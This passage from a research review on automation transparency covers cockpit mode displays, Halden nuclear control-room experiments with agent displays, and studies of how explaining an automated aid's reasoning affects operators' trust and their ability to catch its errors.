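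The groups also differed in experience. Pilots with the new display had flown the MD-11 for 604 hours on average, compared with 1,022 for those with training alone and 1,672 for those with neither. Feary and colleagues argue that the display would have looked even better if the groups had been evenly matched. They are probably right, though pilots with fewer hours may also drop the old labels more quickly.

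Even with the new strip, which names the airplane's current behavior, pilots had trouble predicting the next one. At the last stop, where the airplane was about to rejoin its path, four of nine pilots in the display group correctly named what it would do next, compared with one of nine in each of the other groups.

The pilots liked the Guidance-FMA and most wanted it on their company's airplanes, but several missed the old labels. One pointed out that controlling speed with the angle of the nose ("speed on pitch") can cause a tailstrike, in which the tail hits the runway, so pilots need to know when the automation is doing this. The behavior name that replaced the labels left that information out. The Intentional FMA, a fuller version of the design, restores it on a second line. Under "280 LATE DESCENT 15000", that line gives the reason for the speed (the economical descent speed plus 20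 knots), the control method and the source of the altitude. Pilots can find answers to more of their questions, but they have several more items to read in glances of under half a second.

### Drawing the flight path

A behavior name is still text, so the pilot has to work out from it where the airplane will go. Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought that making pilots interpret text was the underlying mistake. In *The Integrated Mode Management Interface*, he argues that people see differences quickly and reliably, whereas reasoning from symbols is slow and fragile. On an old round airspeed dial, for example, a pilot can tell from the angle of the needle roughly where the speed lies in its range, without reading a number. Hutchins wanted any two conditions that mean different things to the pilot to look different on the screen.

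Hutchins describes how airlines coped without such a display. The MD-88's manual listed four ways to climb, but he counted eleven combinations of modes underlying them. United Airlines didn't teach vertical navigation at its training center and left pilots to learn it on scheduled flights. Southwest put metal covers over the buttons that engaged vertical and lateral navigation on its 737s.

His interface shows the modes as icons in two panels, one for the vertical path and one for the lateral. The pilot touches an icon to engage a mode, so the panel replaces the usual row of knobs and buttons and adds to the annunciator. Both pilots can look at it together and discuss what the airplane will do. A working prototype ran in a NASA simulator. His case for it is theoretical, though, and doesn't include a comparison of pilots with and without the interface, like the one done for the Guidance-FMA.

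Airline pilots could see their horizontal path on the moving map, which draws the route ahead, but they had to combine labels, speeds and altitudes to work out their vertical path. In the MIT thesis *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, Vakil (1996) addressed this problem with a side view of the flight, placed under the map and drawn to the same width.

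On Vakil's display, a solid magenta line marks the programmed path and a dashed one marks the altitude the pilot has set. A green line shows where the airplane will actually go. Text at the top gives the current mode and the modes that should follow it. Circles on the green line mark where the mode will change, green for changes the pilot commanded and yellow for those the automation will make on its own.

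To draw the green line, the software extends the airplane's present motion in a straight line until it meets something that would change the mode, such as the set altitude or a speed limit. It then predicts how the airplane will behave in the new mode and extends the line again. If the airplane is losing speed in a steep climb, for example, the line climbs to the point where the low-speed protection will take over, then bends to the shallower climb that the protection allows. The forecast uses current conditions, so a change of wind moves the line. Vakil notes that the forecast becomes more accurate as the airplane approaches the point of change, which is when the pilot most needs it.

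### What the side view changed

Vakil tested the display with eight airline pilots who had flown highly automated Boeings. Each pilot watched the instruments while a researcher flew, and pressed a button to speak up when something seemed wrong. The pilots also had a side task to keep them busy. They met the same seven problems with and without the new display, in different airspace each time so that they wouldn't recognize them. A third of the runs contained no problem. Comparing each pilot's own results with and without the display avoided the mismatch in experience that affected the MD-11 test.

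Five of the seven problems show where the picture helped:

| Problem | Average result with the side view | Statistical confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overspeed protection cuts in during a hurried descent | Pilots spoke up 40.3 seconds sooner | 95% |
| The ground transmitter guiding the landing fails | 17.2 seconds sooner | 80% |
| A tailwind pushes the airplane off its descent path | 4.7 seconds sooner | Not significant |
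| The airplane fails to level off at the set altitude | Strayed 45.8 feet less | Not significant |
| The other pilot sets the wrong altitude | Strayed 117.1 feet more | Not significant |

In the hurried descent, the display's side view let pilots see in advance that the protection would engage and that the airplane would cross the next point too high. Some quoted the distances from the display when they told the controller they couldn't comply. Without the side view, pilots had to notice the speed gradually approaching its limit and work out what would happen next.

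The failure to level off resembles the canceled altitude capture that Rushby analyzed. The researcher switched to vertical speed mode just before the level-off, supposedly to give the passengers a smoother ride, and the airplane flew through the set altitude. The side view showed the green line running past the dashed one. But pilots were already watching the altitude scale, which showed the same error directly, and the side view made little difference. When the altitude was set wrong, several pilots caught the mistake by watching the other pilot's hand on the knob. Vakil concludes that the side view helps little when another display already shows the relevant fact.

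With only eight pilots, each result is uncertain. If the display made no difference and the seven comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 95% confidence is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The overspeed result is more believable than it would be from that calculation alone, because the pilots said aloud that they were using the display. The pilots were also volunteers, and Vakil suspected they were unusually keen on new cockpit technology. Their only task was to monitor. Some later airliners, including the Boeing 787, have a display that shows the flight path from the side.

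### Fewer modes

Guidance-FMA and the side view show more clearly how the existing automation works, without changing its rules. Boeing researchers tried changing the rules. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that they counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner and found that pilots missed 30 to 40% of changes to the mode labels, even though the display drew a green box around each new label.

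Two incidents from Rosenkrans's article show how easily pilots can miss a change in autopilot mode. In 2007, the first officer of a DC-9 wiped down the controls with a wet cloth and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold. Light turbulence hid the slow climb, and the airplane had risen past 34,250 feet before an alert sounded. The same year, a 737-700 flew through another airplane's wake during a turn. The autopilot's roll mode changed by itself to one that no longer steered toward the assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

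The Boeing design has seven modes, which cover ordinary flight, approach, landing, abandoned landings and taxiing. Its indications describe what the airplane does, such as CLIMB or LEFT TURN. The automation does each task the way a pilot would by hand, so pilots don't have to memorize a separate rule for every mode. The display shows whether the airplane is following the flight plan or a target the pilot has just dialed in, and a preview line shows the effect of a new target before the pilot commits to it.

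That preview would have helped with the autopilot Degani and Heymann studied, in which setting a lower altitude could lead to either a level-off or an endless climb. A pilot who saw the climb drawn on the screen would not have needed to know the rule that determined which would happen. Reducing the number of modes goes further because it also removes the transitions between them. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group later recommended this approach for the long term.

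Boeing researchers tested the new interface experimentally and published the results in 2006. Randall Mumaw, who helped to design it, has since written that a handful of redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. As a designer he may judge such work favorably, and his statement covers several projects without giving the size of the effect for each. In 2013 Boeing received a patent on the ideas, *Apparatuses and methods for displaying autoflight information* (Boorman, Griffin and Gunn, 2013). Boorman had presented the design with Mumaw in 2004.

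### An interpreter beside the old strip

No airline flies the seven-mode cockpit. Mumaw's later paper, *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* (2021), proposes a cheaper change, an "interpreter" display that a manufacturer could add to an existing cockpit without changing the annunciator, the control panel or the automation. The display would show, in a simple graphical form, what the automation is doing now and what it will do next. This would answer two of Wiener's three questions from the 757 cockpits, but not "Why did it do that?"

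NASA was meanwhile testing closely related displays. In *Evaluation of Onboard System State and Path Awareness Technologies During Transport Operations*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to compare a display called "Automation Does What?" with a cockpit modeled on the Boeing 787. Mumaw was one of the researchers, and he thanks several of the others for help with the interpreter display, so the two displays are probably versions of the same idea. The comparison relied on guided discussion and pilots' comments, which can show whether pilots found the display useful but are weak evidence that it prevents errors.

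Another NASA simulator study, *Increasing Pilots Understanding of Future Automation State*, tested a display with ten airline crews. The display predicts the airplane's path for the next five minutes from the automation's current state and the crew's instructions to it. It addresses a weakness of ordinary cockpits, whose path indications assume constant conditions. An airplane that slows as it descends, for example, won't follow the indicated path, and the crew may wrongly believe that it will meet an altitude limit.

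An add-on gives a busy pilot one more place to look, and the eye-tracking studies found that pilots already spend very little time looking at the mode labels. Its software must also predict exactly what the automation will do. If the interpreter's version of a rule differs from the autopilot's, it will draw a path that the airplane won't fly, and a pilot who trusts the picture has less reason to check the strip. A controller could also change the plan within five minutes.

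### Why cockpits have changed little

Mumaw blames the slow pace on economics, and in particular on common type ratings, certification risk and the cost of training.

A type rating qualifies a pilot to fly a particular kind of airliner. If a new version is close enough to the old one, the two can share a rating, and an airline can move its pilots between them after a short course. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to avoid new mode names and a new control panel, which would put the shared rating at risk. The same incentive shaped Boeing's decisions about MCAS.

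A mixed fleet also raises a safety concern. A pilot who switches between the old strip and a new one could carry over habits from the old one. The MD-11 test is somewhat reassuring, because pilots with hundreds of hours on the old labels did well with the new ones after one evening of study. But none of them had to switch back the next day, as pilots in a mixed fleet would.

Certification also favors familiar displays. *Evaluation Issues for a Flight Deck Interface* (Mumaw, Haworth and colleagues, 2019), a NASA report written to help the FAA judge cockpit displays, calls it "incredibly rare" for a manufacturer to change an entire interface. Regulators normally evaluate one element at a time, such as a new symbol, alert or touch screen. The report lists 40 questions about how well a display supports the crew and finds that some are not backed by any FAA rule. A manufacturer therefore has to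 prove that a clearer display is safe, while the old one may break no rule.

In 2006, the FAA updated its rules for flight guidance systems and advised making the existing strip more noticeable. It recommended that the strip draw attention to an armed mode becoming active, for example with a box or a flashing label that lasts about ten seconds. Boeing researchers had already reported that pilots often miss such a box.

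The news from 2026 mostly fits this pattern. Garmin launched a new family of displays for small airplanes. According to AVweb's *Garmin Debuts AXIS For GA Panels*, the interface is so familiar that pilots used to Garmin's earlier panels would need very little extra training. That familiarity appeals to buyers, and it is also why such products change slowly. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands*, reports that the FAA issued new draft guidance in August, but it concerns how pilots give commands as cockpits move beyond switches and knobs.

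SyberJet, a maker of light business jets, is building its own flight deck with six touch screens and an AI assistant called SyberPilot, according to AVweb's *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System*. One of its test pilots hopes the flight deck will suit people without extensive training on the avionics. As a small company with a new airplane, SyberJet has fewer existing customers to keep on a shared rating. It plans to begin flight tests in 2027 and deliver the first airplanes in 2032. If the assistant anticipates what the pilot needs, as the company intends, the pilot will have to be able to predict its next action, as with other automation.

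## Agent displays in nuclear control rooms

A nuclear crew that hands a start-up to an agent gives up much more of its work than the pilots did in the Guidance-FMA and side-view tests, where the automation handled only speed and flight path. Several people in the crew also have to keep track of what the agent does, while those pilots worked one at a time. Researchers in Halden, Norway, have studied this situation since the late 1990s with professional crews running a simulated plant. They tested displays for small automatic devices and for an agent that ran the procedures, and only the displays for small devices clearly helped.

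### The Halden simulator and its crews

The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Halden, Norway, runs a nuclear research program for regulators, utilities and laboratories in other countries. According to the OECD Halden Reactor Project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013), the control room research began in 1967, when members wanted to know whether computers could supervise and control a reactor. The control room laboratory, HAMMLAB, dates from 1983.

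In HAMMLAB, operators sit at workstations, read procedures on a screen and share large overview displays, rather than standing at boards of switches, dials and alarm tiles as they would in a conventional control room. Researchers can therefore swap one version of a display for another without rebuilding anything.

The crews are licensed operators from working plants, usually a supervisor, a reactor operator and a turbine operator. In many of the experiments, a process expert scores the crew's actions against a list prepared for each scenario. Researchers also time the crew's responses and measure situation awareness and workload.

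Most experiments on automation are much less realistic. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* examines an influential 2014 review of how the amount of automation affects people. Only four of the review's 18 studies included anyone other than students. A student who learned an invented task that morning has hardly any mental model for a display to build on. A reactor operator may have run the same procedure for ten years, so a display that helps the student could be useless to the operator.

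Realistic studies use licensed crews, which are scarce. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one licensed crew took part in HAMMLAB studies in 2022 and seven in 2023.

### Showing what the small devices are doing

Besides interlocks, controllers and protections, the Halden plant simulators contain two other kinds of automatic device, limitations and programs. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, define a limitation as a device that keeps a value within its preset operating range, and a program as one that switches a group of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

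Ordinary plant displays show what automatic devices such as interlocks do to the equipment, which often isn't enough to identify the device responsible. If an operator presses "start" and a pump stays off, the pump may be broken, or an interlock may be blocking it. The operator has to check the interlock's conditions to find out which.

*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve, Strand and Saarni, 2002) reports two experiments in which licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction in a full-scale simulator. With one interface, they had to infer the automation's activity from the plant's behavior, while the other reported it explicitly in graphics and words.

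In the first experiment, the explicit interface made no clear difference to how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the results pointed to specific changes in its design. In the second, it had a clear effect. This suggests that an operator display can fail in its first trial because of its details, even when the idea behind it is sound. The researchers then drew up recommendations for designing such feedback.

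In the first two of their three experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency for all five kinds of device and found that it benefited human performance. They say these results "appear to validate" the design principle at the component level.

The two pairs of experiments are probably the same. Jamieson and Skraaning's list of Halden studies includes "Human-Centered Automation" experiments in 2000 and 2001, and *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes how researchers later reanalyzed the laboratory's experiments from 1997 to 2010. If they are the same, the case for component displays rests on two experiments, not four, and an experiment that showed "no clear effect" on joint performance in 2002 was counted in favor of transparency in 2019. The later analysis may have used better statistics or other measures, so the two findings don't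 necessarily conflict, but the benefit looks less uniform than the 2019 summary suggests.

Programs also fall somewhere between components and agents. A program that starts a lubrication pump, waits for oil pressure and then starts the main pump carries out a short procedure. It differs from the start-up agent mainly in how much work it does and how many conditions it checks. If showing programs helped, the value of transparency may decline gradually as automation takes on longer tasks, leaving designers no sharp boundary to rely on.

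### An agent that starts the plant

In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, an agent carried out the procedures and had its own displays, but the benefits found in the first two experiments did not recur.

This was very probably the 2009 HAMMLAB experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning describe in their 2018 talk, since that experiment combined this kind of automation with a test of transparency. The automation took a simulated boiling water reactor from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring for deviations while the plant was running normally. When something in the plant failed, the operators had to support the automation. They had never worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant.

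The researchers also varied the staffing of several reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Together with transparency, these factors give at least 16 possible combinations, which is a lot for a small number of crews to cover. A benefit that appeared only in some combinations would be hard to detect.

Jamieson and Skraaning searched the 2009 data for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They looked for unusually poor awareness or performance and checked these cases against video, simulator logs and interviews. A process expert also watched the crew and pressed one button when it seemed to lose track of the plant and another when it caught up. They found 17 probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 cases in which the crew was in the loop. After experts analyzed the 17 events, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not dropped as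 expected.

This helps explain the disappointing result for the agent displays, because a display designed to keep operators in the loop can't improve performance much if they usually stay in the loop without it.

Operators at the Swedish plants Ringhals and Oskarshamn explained to Andersson (2010) how they worked with an automatic turbine system that could start the turbine in manual, step-by-step or fully automatic mode. In *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, Andersson describes an out-of-the-loop problem and a loss of skill, which he attributes to too little practice in training and on the job.

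The two findings can both be right. The Halden crews had learned their skills at plants where people still did the start-up themselves, and those skills could not fade during an experiment lasting a few days. An operator who has watched an agent start the turbine for ten years may need the agent display much more than those crews did.

### Why the agent displays may not have helped

Skraaning and Jamieson attribute the difference to the type of automation and advise developers not to assume that transparency will bring the same benefits for agents. The advice is sensible, but the cause is still uncertain. The third experiment differed from the first two in its automation and displays, and probably in its crews and scenarios, so any of these could explain the difference.

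The explanation that best fits the other Halden results is that operators already knew the procedure. An operator who has performed a start-up many times can see a valve open and recognize the step. Interlocks and protections are harder to follow because a plant has many of them and they act when conditions require it, not in a familiar order. A display would therefore give the crew more new information about these devices than about the agent.

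An earlier experiment with procedures supports the same conclusion. In 2002, operators in HAMMLAB used a computerized procedure system at four levels of automation. Their situation awareness improved as the system did more, but response time, task performance and workload showed no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning report a large effect on awareness, a partial eta-squared of 0.30. This statistic is the share of variation due to a factor after setting aside the other factors in the analysis. The value comes from a test for a steady trend across the four levels. Partial eta-squared for the overall test follows from its F statistic and degrees of freedom, F(3,63) = 2.68:

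(2.68 × 3) / (2.68 × 3 + 63) ≈ 0.11

The overall effect is therefore smaller, and its p-value was 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Critics also thought the questionnaire used to measure awareness was unfamiliar and that differences between scenarios had hidden other effects. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the questionnaire had worked in another HAMMLAB experiment and that similar methods had detected expected effects before. Even on the more cautious reading, there is no sign that operators lost track of a procedure when a computer ran more of it.

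If familiarity is the reason, agent displays should help most when the agent does something the operators don't expect, such as taking an unusual branch, skipping a step or waiting on a false reading. They should also help crews at new plants, who have never performed the procedures by hand.

A second possibility is that a separate window divided the crew's attention. An interlock's status can appear beside its pump, where the operator is already looking, but the agent's activity appeared on separate displays. If this was the problem, crews would look less at the plant displays when the agent displays were on, and putting the same information into the plant displays would restore the benefit. Halden has tools that could help to check this, such as head tracking. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* lists a study that used it to see how operators use overview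 displays.

Dividing attention may also affect the crew as a team. When an operator reads a procedure aloud, everyone hears which step the operator has reached, but an agent can move to the next step silently. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with an automated agent, and they found no useful guidance on this in earlier research. If only the turbine operator reads the agent's display, the supervisor may not know what the agent is doing.

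If the only problem were that the agent displays contained too much information, crews would report more workload and respond more slowly when using them, especially in complex scenarios. A shorter version would work better, but moving all the information into the plant displays wouldn't solve the problem. Overload might not show up in average results if the displays helped crews in quiet scenarios and hindered them in busy ones.

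There may also have been too few crews to detect a real benefit. Suppose each crew works both with and without the display. Let d be the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements across crews. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, researchers need roughly this many crews:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 7.84 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Studies with small samples need two or three more crews than the formula gives.

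| Size of improvement (d) | Crews needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (very large) | 10 |
| 0.8 (large) | 15 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 34 |

With the eight crews who took part in HAMMLAB studies in 2022 and 2023, researchers would have had about a 23% chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement. Having each crew run several scenarios adds some precision but does not remove the differences between crews.

Even with more crews, chance could also produce mixed results. If transparency helped equally in all three experiments and each had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, at least one would still miss it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The third experiment's failure to find the benefit again therefore doesn't show that agent displays have none. If sample size was the only problem, the measurements should lean in favor of the displays, with a wide margin of error.

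The agent displays might also have done better in a later test after another round of design. Skjerve and colleagues' first experiment on component-level automation showed no clear effect but revealed what to change, and the second succeeded.

A future experiment could distinguish between several of these explanations by showing crews the same information about an agent either in a separate window or on the plant displays. The agent would follow the procedure the crew knows in half the scenarios and depart from it in the other half. If familiarity explains the 2009 result, the display should help only when the agent departs from the procedure, wherever the information appears. If divided attention is the cause, the location should matter in both kinds of scenario.

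### Building the automation into a picture of the plant

Ecological interface design shows the physical limits on the plant, such as the conservation of mass and energy, so that an operator can see when something breaks them. According to the Research Council of Norway, such displays are meant to give people what they need to monitor and control a complex system and handle emergencies. One direction for a Norwegian project on these methods was "transparent automation".

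An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from an agent display. A controller keeps a tank half full. Normally, 48 kilograms of water flow in each second and 48 flow out through the outlet pipe. When a leak starts to drain another four kilograms per second, the controller opens its valve further until 52 kilograms flow in, and the level stays the same. A display of the controller's activity might read "Level control: normal", which is true because the controller is holding the level.

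An ecological display could compare the flows with the tank's contents:

inflow − outflow = change in the amount stored

The left side is 52 − 48 = 4 kilograms per second, and the right side is zero because the level is steady. The missing 4 kilograms per second must be going somewhere else. If the display draws the two flows as bars joined by a line, the line tilts because the flows differ, while the level marker stays still. The operator can see this mismatch without knowing the controller's rules.

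*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008), by Burns, Skraaning, Jamieson and colleagues, examined how ecological displays affect situation awareness. If familiarity with the procedure explains the 2009 result for agent displays, ecological displays should help most in events that no procedure covers, where the crew has to work out what is wrong from the plant itself.

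Ecological displays show the results of the agent's actions but not its reasons or its next step. In the start-up example, such a display would show that heat had stopped entering the steam line, but the operator would still have to find out whether the agent was holding on purpose.

Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. Halden has also built task-based displays, which gather the information operators need for one task. A start-up display could show the agent's current step next to the steam line it is heating, with the energy balance drawn around both. The crew could then check the agent's reported step against the state of the plant without looking elsewhere.

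### When the automation fails

Laboratory studies have often simulated an automation failure by making the automation stop or give a wrong answer at random. Skraaning and Jamieson consider this too narrow. Their classification of automation failures, which Skraaning presents in his 2024 talk, draws on airline accidents, including the two 737 MAX crashes.

The main kinds of failure would look quite different on an agent display. The start-up examples below are invented:

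| Kind of failure | Example during a start-up | What the agent display would show |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary: the automation itself breaks | The agent's software crashes at step 41. | A frozen "Step 41", much like a planned hold, unless the display also shows whether the agent is running. |
| Systemic: the automation acts on bad data | A sensor reads too high, so the agent stops heating. | A reason that is true of the reading and false of the pipe. |
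| Systemic: automatic systems conflict | The agent opens a valve and a protection closes it again. | "Opening valve", repeated, with no mention of the protection. |
| Breakdown in human-automation interaction | The agent enters a mode the crew doesn't know about. | The mode, if the designers chose to include it. |
| Human or organizational slip | An operator enters 420 °C as the target instead of 400 °C. | The wrong target, which another operator can catch. |

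The display is most useful for the last two. For the systemic failures, the crew needs information from outside the agent, such as a second sensor, the activity of the protections or an energy balance.

Skraaning and his colleagues study systemic failures in HAMMSAT, a smaller laboratory with a simulator of a single small modular reactor. Operators work there alone, using the simulator's original interface and built-in automation. In Skraaning's example, the automation works toward its goals without detecting that equipment has failed and hides the failure from the operator, while different automatic systems work against each other.

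Testing individuals eases the shortage of crews, because three operators from one crew provide three sets of results. But it leaves out the colleagues who might have noticed the problem, so it can't show how a full crew would cope. The researchers first want to learn how these failures affect operators, and then to find and test ways to help them. IFE's 2025 program lists a second HAMMSAT experiment on operators' responses to systemic failure and a talk by Jamieson and Skraaning called "Reviewing and Rethinking Automation Transparency".

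The work matters for small modular reactors because their developers expect to need fewer operators. Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues (2022), in *Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors*, count more than 70 designs in development. Supporters often argue that more automation and built-in safety features allow smaller crews, but the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority warns in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating experience yet supports this. Arigi and Eitrheim (2024), in *Staffing in Small Modular Reactors*, describe staffing policy as an open question because the designs and their uses vary widely.

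Smaller crews will probably rely more on software to work through procedures. Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim designed a computer-based procedure tool for small reactors, called HELP, and tried it with licensed operators. They note that designers have little guidance on such tools, particularly for control rooms that run several reactors. Skraaning and colleagues ask how much operators need to know about how the software works in any computer-based procedure.

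The October 2026 program in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* includes a session on cooperating with adaptive procedures and a simulator study of how operators perform when they lose their overview display. Designers of agent displays will also have to ask how operators perform without them, because one computer failure could disable both the agent and the display a crew depends on to follow it. The crew would then have to take over using only the plant instruments.

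## What happens when an agent shows its reasons and predictions

The Halden researchers compared crews with and without agent displays. Other studies, mostly military, start with a sparse display and add content in layers, usually in the order of the SAT levels: what the agent proposes, then why, then what it expects to happen. If results improve at one step, the researchers can attribute the improvement to the content added there.

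These experiments measure four outcomes: how often operators follow the agent when it is right, how often they catch its errors, how hard they work, and how well they understand the situation. These don't always improve together. Many experiments combine the first two into a single accuracy figure. A display that makes people agree more often with a mostly reliable agent can raise that figure even if they catch no more of its errors.

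### Adding a layer at a time

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Every participant did three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. In three missions per block, the agent's advice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

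Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a systematic review, reports that in experiments of this kind people got better at both accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones.

Reasons could help operators catch the agent's bad plans. If an operator knows that the commander wants a quiet approach, and the agent's reasons mention only speed, the operator can easily see what is missing. But when an agent is wrong in three missions out of eight, people also learn to check everything it proposes. And with only three bad plans per block, one lucky guess raises a participant's error-catching score by about 33 percentage points.

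Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had participants supervise a three-vehicle convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Separate groups saw different amounts of the agent's reasoning. In the first experiment, participants had information only about the route they were on. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent, meaning less likely to accept a suggestion they should have refused. The group shown a further layer of reasoning, which created ambiguity, was more complacent and performed worse. The fog message with the confusing "1 hour" appears to come from this experiment.

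In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the agent's reasons had little effect. Differences between individuals mattered more. As in the familiarity explanation for the Halden crews, a reason is most useful when it contains something the operator couldn't already see or work out.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the display for the robot that travels with an infantry squad. They split 45 students into three groups. The first saw the robot's current status, the second also saw the hazards and constraints affecting it, and the third saw all of this plus projections and their uncertainty. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose only in the second. The abstract still concludes that the research demonstrates the potential of such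 displays to improve situation awareness.

The experiment was too small to settle the question either way. For two separate groups of n people, the Halden sample-size formula gives n ≈ 15.7 / d², where d is the effect size. With about 15 students in a group, d must be about 1.0 for an 80% chance of detection, so the experiment would probably have missed any improvement that wasn't very large.

### Agreeing more without catching more

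Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used versions of one computer task in a series of experiments, mostly with students. In each mission, the participant picks the better of two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Percentages show how much each factor counts. Symbols on the map, such as rain or traffic, change a vehicle's scores if they lie on its path. A decision aid recommends one vehicle, and in most versions it is wrong in about a fifth of the missions because it missed a symbol or miscalculated its effect.

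A sparse display shows how heavily the aid weighs each factor, and a fuller one adds the aid's score for each vehicle and the calculation behind it. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants with the fullest display accepted correct advice 94% of the time, against 88% with a less detailed one. They were no more likely to reject wrong advice. If such an aid is right in 80 missions out of 100, the fullest display would lead to about five more correct decisions than the less detailed one.

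Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found much the same pattern with 73 students in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025). The fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% (d = 0.43). The rate of rejecting wrong advice did not change significantly, and was numerically highest with the sparse display.

These researchers use two measures from signal detection theory to separate good judgment from a habit of agreeing. H is the share of right advice the operator accepts, and F is the share of wrong advice accepted. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

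d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first measure, d′ (not the effect size d), shows how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. The second, c, shows the operator's bias toward agreeing or disagreeing with the advice, and a negative value means a bias toward agreeing. The acceptance figures for wrong advice below are invented, but the other figures are close to the averages that Tatasciore and colleagues report.

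| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice that is right (H) | 88% | 92% |
| Accepts advice that is wrong (F) | 28% | 34% |
| Judgment (d′) | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Lean (c) | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Correct decisions in 100 missions, with the aid right in 80 | 85 | 87 |

With the fuller display, the operator makes two more correct decisions but misses more of the aid's errors and is hardly better at telling right advice from wrong.

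Results vary between experiments. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students used an automated aid more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload with a fuller display. The article also describes earlier experiments in which judgment improved mainly because people accepted more good advice. It cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

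*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports a similarly mixed result on a different task. An explanation raised participants' trust in an automated aid from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.37). When the aid was wrong, participants followed it 71% of the time, and the explanation made no difference to that rate.

One theory is that people examine information only as closely as they think is worthwhile. If the aid is usually right, checking its arithmetic is usually a waste of effort. The experiment with the 94% figure supports this, because participants with the fullest display rejected wrong advice less often when the aid was more reliable (d = 0.43). Mercado's agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave people a strong reason to check. An agent would have to be wrong far less often than that to be allowed to run a power plant start-up, so its operators would have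 even less reason to check than the Australian students did.

Warning operators when an agent is unsure might help them check its advice at the right moments. In a test of this idea with 131 students, about half saw each of the aid's recommendations labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. On the less confident missions, the students who saw labels rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the labels brought no overall gain.

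Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simplified ship-collision task. In their other experiment, they told participants before the task which features of the situation the aid used, and participants then followed the aid more and performed better. That instruction is a global explanation in Jalaeian and colleagues' sense. It worked through the operators' mental model and took up no room on the screen.

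### Reasons without a recommendation

In nearly all these experiments the agent gives both a recommendation and its reasons, so the results can't show which of the two helped. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They randomly assigned 142 students to see no extra information, the aid's final score for each vehicle, or the scores and how they were calculated. Every student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

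Recommendations raised people's accuracy from 85% to 89%, even though the aid was right in only 82.5% of missions. The aid presumably helped because it made different mistakes than people did.

With recommendations, students who had extra information chose correctly 91% of the time, significantly more often than those without it (d = 0.50). Without recommendations, the information produced no detectable gain. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the information improved performance only alongside a recommendation. Their data don't fully support this, because a direct test found no significant difference in the benefit between the two situations (p = 0.28).

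The students who received extra information also had to say after each mission whether that information had been accurate, and they got feedback on their answers. The other students watched a three-second countdown instead. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice in checking the information.

The clearest result concerns the amount of detail:

| Extra information | Average time for a correct decision | Rated workload (0–100) |
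|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Final scores only | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Scores with the calculation | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

Suppose a vehicle's travel-time score is 12 and traffic on its path adds 5. An aid that misses the traffic shows 12 instead of 17. A student who sees only that number has to redo the sum to find the mistake. If the display also shows the calculation, the student may notice at a glance that the traffic symbol is missing above the bar. A display with an intermediate amount of information can therefore be worse than one with less or more. This complicates experiments that treat transparency as a single scale from low to high.

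Operators could check the start-up agent's message more easily if it read "Valve metal 18 °C cooler than pipe, limit 20 °C, sensor A" instead of "Valve metal within limits", because the longer message shows the figures behind the result.

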